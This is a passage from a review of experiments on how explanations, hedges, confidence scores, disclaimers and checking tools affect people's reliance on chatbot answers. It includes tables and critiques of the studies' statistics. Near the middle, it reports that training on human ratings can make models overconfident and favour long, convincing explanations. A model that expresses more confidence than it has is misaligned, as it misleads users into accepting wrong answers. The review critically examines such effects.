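Participants who trusted the AI more said they used its explanations more and the documents less, though both relationships were weak. The paper also reports that trust in the AI and use of its verdicts were positively correlated across the whole sample (0.43) but negatively correlated within each of the three groups. These results are very unlikely to both be right, because the groups didn't differ much in trust or in how often they used the verdicts. The experiment's findings on the link between trust and reliance are therefore best disregarded.

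The finding that explanations of the verdict did little harm appears to conflict with *To Believe or Not To Believe*, where people with AI-written explanations accepted more answers and missed more errors. The purpose of the explanations may account for part of the difference. The researchers there told a model to justify each extracted answer, even though about 30% of the answers were wrong. Sometimes the model explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations, so a model that always complied might have misled people more. Warren and colleagues' explanations also supported wrong verdicts, but they referred to specific passages in documents that most participants opened. Several participants said they caught mistakes by comparing the explanations with the documents.

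Łajewska and Balog tested how explanations that reveal an answer's weaknesses affect trust. Participants compared two responses, one that drew on relevant documents and one that either covered a single aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory. They chose the one they trusted more, first without explanations and then with them. The explanations listed supporting passages, linked each statement to its source, or indicated whether the response left out important aspects. When a response came from memory, participants read that it had "no traceable origin".

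Participants trusted the better response more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations, and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, their trust switched from the worse response to the better one. Links for each statement produced 27 of these switches, lists of passages 23 and notes on coverage 19. Trust therefore shifted toward the better responses, which a rise in average trust alone wouldn't show. But only 21 crowd workers made the 300 comparisons, and six of them made 60%. The researchers recorded how much participants said they trusted the responses, but not whether anyone used the answers. The researchers also knew which response was weaker and wrote the explanations accordingly, whereas a commercial chatbot would have to detect the weakness itself.

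### Which explanations help

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues provides the clearest evidence that an ordinary one-sided explanation can help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Eighty university students answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was wrong on four. The students were split into four groups of 20, each given a different kind of support. The researchers recorded how often students agreed with the AI's right answers and how often they replaced its wrong ones with the correct option.

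| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

AI-written explanations improved both rates. Students who saw them were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, AI-written explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, and students who saw them corrected only 16.2% of wrong answers.

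The LSAT result is large, but everyone saw the same ten questions, so the improvement on wrong answers came from the explanations of only four mistakes. Explanations of other mistakes might not reveal the errors as well. The two experiments also used different models, so the type of puzzle may not fully explain the contrast in results. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

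A likely reason for the success is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the explanation. The student can compare each step with the passage, as someone solving a maze can compare a highlighted path with the walls. The self-contradictory answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, the mathematics diagrams and the fact-checking documents also gave people something to compare. An explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check because the student has to translate sentences back into shapes. The man on warfarin can't check the paragraph about the stomach lining unless he already knows how the two drugs interact.

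This account fits most, but not all, of the experiments. The traces in Palod and colleagues' experiment seemed to help people who supposedly couldn't check the science, while the highlights in *HoT* pointed to facts that people could check and still made them worse at catching errors. People who can check the reasoning also may not do so, particularly when it sounds confident or omits the step that matters.

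### Users who know the subject

Someone could object that these experiments tested the wrong people, because explanations may be meant for users who know enough to judge them, such as a pharmacist reading about drug interactions. Fok and Weld's point that checking an answer takes knowledge supports this objection.

Palod and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether the effect of explanations depends on what people already know, because participants said how well they knew each problem before they judged the answer. When they said they knew the solution immediately, they judged 80.0% of answers correctly with no explanation, 79.2% with a summary of the trace, 76.9% with a one-sided explanation, 63.6% with the full trace and 61.5% with a two-sided explanation. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they did best with the full trace, judging 58.9% correctly, and worst with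 no explanation, at 46.7%. If anything, explanations helped the people who knew less. But participants rated their own knowledge, and some of the percentages for those who said they knew the solution could come from as few as 13 judgements.

Knowledgeable users may do well with an AI without learning anything from its explanations. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people working with a language model had outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have succeeded partly by answering for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. A pharmacist could likewise reject an AI's advice about ibuprofen without reading its explanation.

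*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for example because it recognised effort instead of just saying "good job". GPT-4 labelled each example, and four of every 20 labels were wrong. Tutors followed 66% of the wrong labels when they saw only the label, and 75% when GPT-4 also gave its reasoning in words. Among the people recruited online, the rate rose from 76% to 80%. The tutors' accuracy figures imply that the written reasoning also led them to accept more of the right labels, about 85% compared with 79%, so it mainly made them more willing to accept labels in general. Highlighting the relevant words in the praise had no clear effect on how often people followed wrong labels. Both highlighting and written reasoning made each judgement take longer.

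This shows that training doesn't necessarily protect people from a persuasive explanation. It is weaker evidence about experts, because the tutors did no better than the other group without AI (70% correct versus 71%). The tutors' average age was 22, and everyone had first completed a short lesson on effective praise. To test the objection properly, researchers would need to recruit people who clearly outperform novices without the AI, then give some of them the AI's answer alone and others the answer with an explanation.

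## Experiments with confidence scores and expressions of doubt

Reading a hedge or a confidence score takes almost no time and no specialist knowledge, so even the man on warfarin, who can't judge a paragraph about the stomach lining, can understand "I'm not sure". But the user has to depend on the tool's estimate of its own reliability. Doubt that appears mainly on wrong answers will help people who heed it tell right answers from wrong ones. If it appears equally often on both, it can only make people more cautious or prompt them to look elsewhere.

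### "I'm not sure, but..."

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 people in the US. (Three of the researchers later worked on the experiment with links and explanations.) Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three saw responses from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of these groups, a random half of the responses began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

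| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in its answers (out of 5) | Answered correctly | Willingness to use it (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by 9, and both effects were statistically significant. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without AI did best, but only because the AI was wrong half the time.

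The first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") and the impersonal hedge didn't differ significantly from each other in their effects on agreement or accuracy, which weakens the evidence for Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the exact wording matters. Within each group, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement more, from 84.7% for unhedged answers to 70.9% for hedged ones, compared with a fall from 79.5% to 73.4% for the first-person hedge. The one clear difference was that people were less willing to use a system with the first-person hedge.

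The next table separates right answers from wrong ones. The d′ values are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Answers | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
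| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

Within the first-person group, d′ was almost the same for hedged and unhedged answers, so hedging an answer mainly made people less willing to accept it. In the impersonal group, d′ was lower for hedged answers. One would expect this from hedges placed at random, which contain no information about which answers are wrong.

The first-person group was better than the group without hedges at telling right answers from wrong ones, even when the answers had no hedge. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful in general. They said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, and a search could reveal which answers were wrong. But Kim and colleagues hadn't planned this breakdown, and it rests on only four right and four wrong answers. The groups may also have differed by chance.

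At a realistic error rate, random hedges would lead people to reject many more right answers than wrong ones. If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and hedges have the same effects as they did within each group, adding a first-person hedge to 1,000 answers would prevent about 4 accepted errors and lead people to reject about 29 more right answers. The impersonal hedge would prevent about 8 errors and lead people to reject about 111 more right answers. The man on warfarin might accept either trade, since he would only have to call a pharmacist, but few people would want it for everyday questions.

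These results come from English speakers in the US. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found high overreliance in all five languages it covered, but also found that models hedge more in Japanese than in English and that how much people rely on answers differs between languages. A phrase that expresses doubt well in one language may therefore not work as well in another.

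### What people infer from the wording

A model's internal probabilities can indicate which of its answers are likely to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches the reader. They recorded the probability a model assigned to its own answer, then showed people the answer with the model's usual explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

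The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Under the bell-curve model used for d′, these scores correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers.

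People also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% and PaLM2 on 50%. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been overconfident even after reading each explanation carefully. The gap in AUC is better evidence that the explanations failed to convey the information in the models' probabilities, because overestimating every answer's reliability by the same amount doesn't change the AUC.

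In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence followed the wording closely. Long explanations, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, also inspired more confidence than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the bare statement). A long explanation after "I'm not sure" may therefore undo some of the hedge's effect.

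The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where it already did, such as when "not sure" accompanied an answer to which the model had assigned a low probability. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the model's actual accuracy, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Because this simulation reused existing ratings and the researchers chose the cut-offs between the three levels to suit the data, a new experiment might find a smaller improvement.

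Even with matched wording, people didn't answer more questions correctly. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39%. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could search the web, which may be why hedges improved their accuracy. Recognising a doubtful answer is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert.

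### Labels, bubbles and percentages

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues in which 5,151 US adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer, most of the indicators expressed confidence. The six versions were:

- no indicator
- a label saying "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same message in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with confident or doubtful wording, such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check

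The question was about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong answer about labetalol recommended starting at 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

The type of indicator had a very small effect on people's first rating of trust, explaining 0.3% of the variation that other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.003). Labels produced the most trust and percentages the least, but the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. None of the indicators led to significantly more or less trust than having no indicator.

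This comparison could hide larger effects, because it combines the high and low versions of each confidence indicator. If "high confidence" raised trust and "low confidence" lowered it by the same amount, the average would not change. But high and low confidence also differed little when compared directly: people rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of five with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. The lower rating is still closer to "mostly accurate" than to "partially accurate", even though some of these people had read that the chatbot was only 30% confident. In the researchers' interviews, people disagreed about what a figure like 30% meant, which may partly explain the weak response.

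People rated both right and wrong answers as more accurate when confidence was high. The increases were similar, with no significant difference. High confidence therefore made people more willing to believe answers in general.

The indicators' effect on trust disappeared once the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. Trust in correct and incorrect answers then differed by 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 before. Averaged across the versions with confidence indicators, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale when the answer turned out to be right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong.

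Trust fell most when the chatbot had been confident and wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge an error more harshly if the indicator led them to expect a correct answer. However, high confidence had also raised people's first impressions of the chatbot, so a larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that they ended up trusting it less than people who had seen the same error with low confidence. The extra drop in trust when the chatbot was confident and wrong was also tiny, with a partial eta squared of about 0.001.

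The experiment measured only ratings based on one static screenshot, and participants didn't have to act on the answer. More importantly, the researchers assigned high and low confidence scores, such as "30%", without regard to whether the answer was right, so the experiment can't show whether accurate scores help people catch errors.

### Doubt that matches the errors

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested the effect of an AI hedging only when it is wrong. Their 210 participants read records of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. One group could see the AI's board. The others had to judge from the AI's message whether it had chosen the right piece.

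When people saw only the AI's original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell them from right ones (AUC 0.50). The researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to messages about wrong placements. People who saw these messages accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 1.0. Some of this improvement came from the descriptions, since a person who asked for a pink spiral can reject one described as blue without any hedge.

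But the researchers could place the hedges this accurately only because they already knew which pieces were wrong. In another version, they based the hedges on the AI model's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying errors (AUC of about 0.55). People followed these hedges too, but their decisions were no better. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges help only when they are accurately targeted, and that badly targeted ones can do more harm than good. Their participants said how they would respond but didn't play the game.

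*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested confidence displays based on a real model's estimates. The researchers asked 192 people with no medical occupation eight difficult medical questions, and the model, GPT-4o mini, was wrong on four. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw red highlighting on the words the model had chosen with the least certainty.

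| Uncertainty shown for | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 | 61.7% |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 | 64.8% |

The d′ values are again calculated from the acceptance rates. None of the displays clearly improved accuracy or the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting words made people agree with the model more often overall, although the red was meant to indicate doubt, possibly because the remaining words looked certain by comparison. A model can also split its probability between two synonyms that state the same fact, so a highlighted word isn't necessarily a factual error.

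People who saw scores for each reasoning step clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no scores, and they searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the scores allowed them to judge the answer without outside help. But people's accuracy didn't improve, so the scores were at best a substitute for checking. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people seem to have searched more after reading a hedge, which gives the user a reason to look elsewhere. A detailed map of arguments and percentages can make an answer look as though somebody has already checked it.

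The accuracy of a confidence score also affects how much people rely on the tool. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people tried to identify the cities in photographs. They then saw an AI's suggestion and confidence score and could change their answers. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence varied.

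| Average stated confidence | Adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

People gained most when the AI was calibrated, meaning its average confidence matched its accuracy. When its confidence was inflated, they took more advice overall, and misuse, which the researchers defined as adopting wrong advice, rose from 28% to 41%. Only 26% of people working with the overconfident AI noticed the problem. The group's trust ratings didn't differ significantly from those of people working with the calibrated AI, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the harm.

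In a second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on its answers. About three-quarters now recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected correct advice more often, so their overall results didn't improve.

People can learn to correct for a miscalibrated score with enough practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, with immediate feedback each time. The AI's answers named the most common colour of dot in an animation, but the colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. Half of the AI's answers counted as wrong.

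People using an overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. They learned to treat a score of 70%, for example, as a sign that the answer was probably wrong. By the last ten rounds, they accepted only 19% of wrong answers and 92% of right ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was about 2.3, compared with about 2.2 for people whose AI had well-calibrated scores. In another version, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high, and 44% of people failed to learn this.

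These participants had two advantages that chatbot users lack. First, they learned straight away whether each answer was right, whereas the man on warfarin may ask about ibuprofen only once and may never find out that the answer was wrong. Second, their scores were far more informative than real ones. Someone who used the scores perfectly would have been right about 97% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 4, compared with about 1 for the internal probabilities in Steyvers and colleagues' study.

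Current models' estimates of their own confidence are better targeted than the random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment but less so than the perfectly targeted ones in the puzzle game, and their usefulness depends on the model and the task. In their audit, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the stated confidence of some 2026 models separated right answers from wrong ones well. Displays based on those models might therefore do better than Villavicencio and colleagues' did with GPT-4o mini, but none of these experiments tested that.

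### The cost of admitting doubt

People may like a chatbot less when it expresses more doubt. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people whose AI hedged in the first person were the least willing to use it, although they answered more questions correctly than people whose AI never hedged. One complained that it was "very non-committal". Their other beliefs about the AI, such as whether it was competent and honest, barely changed (3.86 out of five compared with 3.90), so they seem to have found it less useful but not less honest. In the MIT experiment, highlighting doubtful sentences also lowered trust.

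Refusing to answer is a stronger expression of doubt, and people like it even less. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, had 599 people rate a series of 18 responses from an AI system. The responses included correct answers, hallucinations that the researchers had prepared and, for most groups, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred hallucinations to refusals even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than the correct answers.

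Giving a reason for refusing, such as a lack of relevant information, made people more satisfied if refusals were rare but not if they were frequent. Nahar and colleagues had thought that people might see an occasional refusal as a sign of caution and consider the system's other answers more reliable, but they found no evidence of this. Their participants were rating answers to general questions, though, and someone deciding whether to take a drug might be more grateful for a refusal.

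These preferences can influence how models behave, because developers often train models to produce the kind of response that people rate above the alternatives. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traced models' overconfidence to this training and found that the raters were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the same process may favour long, convincing explanations. A company could therefore make its chatbot overconfident without intending to.

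Expressing doubt doesn't always make people less willing to use a system. Impersonal hedges had no such effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty increased trust and satisfaction and improved performance. Warren and colleagues' results also suggest that accuracy matters far more than the indicator once people know whether an answer was right. Participants' willingness to use the chatbot again then averaged 3.58 out of five if it had been right and 1.76 if it had been wrong, and the type of indicator made no measurable difference.

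But a company loses from overconfidence only if users discover the errors. Warren and colleagues told every participant the truth within minutes. A chatbot user sees the hedge immediately but may never discover the error it warned about. If the man takes the ibuprofen and has a bleed, he may blame the warfarin and keep trusting the chatbot.

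## Experiments with warnings, withheld content and checking tools

Hedges and confidence scores leave users to decide whether to check an answer, while other designs push them to think or check before accepting it. The idea goes back to an experiment on nutrition decisions in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt quick, habitual agreement with an AI. A designer might make people wait for the AI's advice, ask for their own answer first, or withhold the direct recommendation.

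These designs can fail at several points. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to check it, detecting the error and changing one's decision. The man on warfarin might doubt the chatbot, open the hospital leaflet, find nothing about ibuprofen and take the pill anyway. Nearly all the studies in the paper's review measured people's final decisions, but few measured whether people doubted the answer or tried to check it.

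### Disclaimers, highlights and implied answers

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 US adults to answer two logic questions from the LSAT and estimate the number of beans in two photographed jars. Participants answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was good or bad at random. One group saw it unchanged, and each of the other groups saw it with one alteration:

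- **Disclaimer:** every piece of advice ended with the same reminder to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** red or pink marked the words that the model had chosen with the least certainty.
- **Implied answer:** the advice argued for an answer without stating it or, for the jars, left out the final calculation.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, leaving out cases where a person's first answer already matched the advice. The d′ values can be calculated from the first two columns.

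| Logic questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Appropriate reliance ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice unchanged | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 0.36 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 0.53 |

People followed wrong advice less often with all three alterations. With highlighting and with implied answers, they also seemed to follow correct advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer raised the appropriate reliance ratio by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.04).

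Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added "just enough friction" to interrupt habitual agreement while leaving the advice easy to use. Highlighting and implied answers took more effort to interpret, which may have discouraged people from using good advice as well as bad. This explanation fits the account in which people weigh effort against benefit, but the researchers didn't test it.

The disclaimer's success could also be due to chance. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio with that of the unaltered advice 12 times, because they tested three alterations and scored the jar task in three ways. One p-value of 0.04 among 12 comparisons is not surprising. An increase in following right advice would distinguish better judgement from caution, but the increase was not significant on its own. The task also had only two questions.

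The researchers had also asked people not to consult other sources, so the disclaimer could at most have led them to reread the advice or think harder.

In the jar task, inaccurate advice could still help. For a jar of 856 beans, an estimate of 700 helps someone who first guessed 300. The next table therefore separates helpful from unhelpful advice. People count as following the advice if they moved their guess more than halfway towards it.

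| Jar estimates | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | Appropriate reliance ratio | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice unchanged | 80% | 61% | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 1.38 | 0.57 |
| Highlighting | 80% | 58% | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Implied answer | 45% | 45% | 1.01 | 0.00 |

Here the disclaimer seems only to have made people more cautious, since d′ hardly changed. People given implied answers followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. They had to finish the calculation themselves, and many may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

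The choice of cut-off affects these figures. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, implied answers reduced the rate at which people followed helpful advice from 91% to 67%, and the rate for unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%. If only near-complete adoption counts, the disclaimer reduced the rate for unhelpful advice from 32% to 21%, and highlighting reduced the rate for helpful advice from 47% to 30%. No alteration significantly improved the ratio at any cut-off.

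### Why the answers didn't improve

None of the changes measurably improved people's final answers in either task. On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time on their own and 46% after getting the advice. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

Rejecting wrong advice improves the final answer only if the person's own answer was right. Most people's first answers to the logic questions were wrong, so someone who rejected bad advice often kept a different wrong answer. Bo and colleagues count this as appropriate self-reliance, but it doesn't raise the score.

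A rough calculation gives only small expected effects on accuracy. The advice was right half the time, so in about 32% of cases (0.5 × 0.64) the advice was right and the person's first answer was wrong, and in about 18% (0.5 × 0.36) the advice was wrong and the person's first answer was right. With the disclaimer, people followed right advice 5 percentage points more often and wrong advice 12 points less often. If those changes were the same whether people's first answers were right or wrong, accuracy should have risen by about 4 points (0.32 × 5 + 0.18 × 12). The same calculation gives a gain of about 1 point for implied answers and a loss of about 1 point for highlighting. With some 200 answers per group, each comparison has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed all three effects.

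For the jars, the average error was 46% of the true count before the advice and 47% after. Poor advice was as common as good advice, and people followed much of both.

On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer group was a partial exception, in that those who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than those who followed right advice.

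### General and specific warnings

An earlier classroom trial, reported by Bo, Kumar and colleagues in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave disclaimers some support. In March and April 2024, students in a Canadian university database course used a tutor built on GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. The 199 students who completed the assignment answered its first question on their own and could then revise their answers with the tutor's help. For a random half of the students, the tutor ended its responses with a reminder to check them.

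The tutor handled this question badly, and students' scores fell after they used it, although their confidence rose. Scores fell by 0.05 out of 1 with disclaimers and by 0.14 without them. This difference wasn't significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.06), though the paper concludes that disclaimers improved performance. Students with disclaimers changed slightly fewer answers, another difference that could be due to chance. Because so much of the advice was poor, the trial can't show whether disclaimers would also have discouraged students from following good advice.

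The trial offers only indirect evidence about checking. Students who saw disclaimers wrote longer messages to the tutor (26 words on average instead of 22), which may mean that they questioned it more carefully. But the researchers added the disclaimers by changing the tutor's instructions, which could also have changed the rest of its responses. In their comments, students asked for guaranteed reliability or easier ways to verify answers, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes "are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

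Blanchard and colleagues describe another trial of a general warning, in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In a separate trial, warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Similarly, the man on warfarin could agree that chatbots make mistakes and still believe what his chatbot says about ibuprofen.

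More specific warnings look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. A notice that a chatbot often misses drug interactions would give the man a reason to doubt this answer in particular. But developers can write such a notice only if they know where their model fails.

### Hiding doubtful content

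A developer that can identify doubtful statements could remove them instead of marking them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, tested this with 148 IBM employees, who imagined they were journalists writing about little-known people. Each read four AI-written biographies in which, on average, 43% of the individual facts were wrong. The researchers presented the biographies in five ways. After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and could open a link to the person's Wikipedia page.

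| How the biography appeared | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Correct judgements | Opened the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.22 | 78% | 58% |
| False facts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 37% |
| True facts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 60% |
| False facts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 59% |
| False facts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 56% |

Removing false facts or making them vague raised trust above the level in the other three groups. It also led to more correct judgements than highlighting the false facts did, but the improvement over the unchanged text was not statistically significant.

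These gains came from better answers, as with a chatbot that searches the web. The researchers had removed the errors, so the gains don't show that people got better at spotting them. The higher trust was therefore deserved, and most people reached it without any extra checking.

The weak result for highlighting is more surprising, since the highlights did mark false facts. People who saw them opened the link less often than any other group. That difference could be due to chance, but they may have relied on the highlighting instead of checking, as people with step-by-step confidence scores seem to have done in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment.

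Hiding content worked under ideal conditions, with every fact already labelled as true or false by human annotators. Suppose a real detector caught 80% of false statements but also flagged 10% of true ones. In biographies like these, where 43% of statements were false, it would hide 344 false statements and 57 true ones out of every 1,000. In a chatbot with 5% false statements, it would hide 40 false ones and 95 true ones per 1,000. Users could notice that text was missing, but they couldn't tell whether the missing statement was true.

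Vagueness also has risks. Replacing "Paris in 1950" with "another country in the 1950s" does little harm in a biography, but a vague dose is useless to a patient. Do and Geyer say their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight.

People didn't seem to mind the missing content. They rated biographies with facts removed 3.07 out of five for completeness, compared with 3.45 for the unchanged text, but the difference was not significant. Nahar and colleagues' participants, by contrast, disliked refusals even more than hallucinations. A partial answer may be more acceptable than none, and few of Do and Geyer's participants knew enough about the people described to notice what was missing.

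### Intending to check

A warning can make people say they will check an answer without making them do it. In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions* (2026), Yu, Chen and colleagues showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of a chatbot answering questions about everyday services or travel and about poor sleep. Half saw the answers with source labels and a short panel, which warned that the answer might be incomplete and recommended checking authoritative sources or asking a professional.

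| | Plain answer | With labels and panel |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to check (out of 7) | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer (out of 7) | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Perceived trustworthiness (out of 7) | 5.39 | 5.20 |
| Opened a source panel at least once | 27% | 42% |

The increase in intention to check was statistically significant, as was the small drop in trustworthiness. But the questions about intention asked whether people would consult authoritative sources or professionals, which the panel had just told them to do, so some may simply have repeated the advice.

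The last row comes closer to measuring behaviour, but its evidence is weaker. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, such as the larger number of college graduates among those who saw the panel, the p-value was 0.07. Opening the source panel also didn't let participants check an answer, because the panel showed only a brief neutral note and the labels under the answers had generic names such as "authoritative source A".

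Yu and colleagues report that "trust calibration" improved, but they calculated it by subtracting intention to check from intention to rely. None of the answers contained an error, so the improvement only means that people became more cautious about correct information. The experiment tested the labels and the panel together, so it can't separate their effects.

### A button that checks the answer

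In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested warnings and checking tools on people who had received false information. They told 477 participants that they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and got a response containing misinformation, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some responses were highly conversational and others were less so.

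The researchers also varied the help people had for checking responses. Some people got none, and others saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. The rest had a button for checking whether evidence supported the response. Some of them could choose whether to click it, while others had to click it before continuing.

People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the assistant seeming less like a machine that lacks intuition and a human touch. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and those who checked were less likely to accept the false claims.

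Nearly half of those with the option to check did so, a much higher rate than for the links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. But the conditions encouraged checking. People had only one response to deal with, the button was part of a product they thought they were testing, and some of the claims were absurd. As with the links, people who chose to click may already have been suspicious. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone who saw it had to click.

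Every response in the experiment contained misinformation, so greater scepticism was always the right reaction. The experiment therefore can't show whether a checking button would reassure people about true answers or make them doubt those too. A commercial version would also have to find the errors itself, and the man on warfarin would be worse off if the tool wrongly confirmed that ibuprofen was safe.

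### When people can search the web

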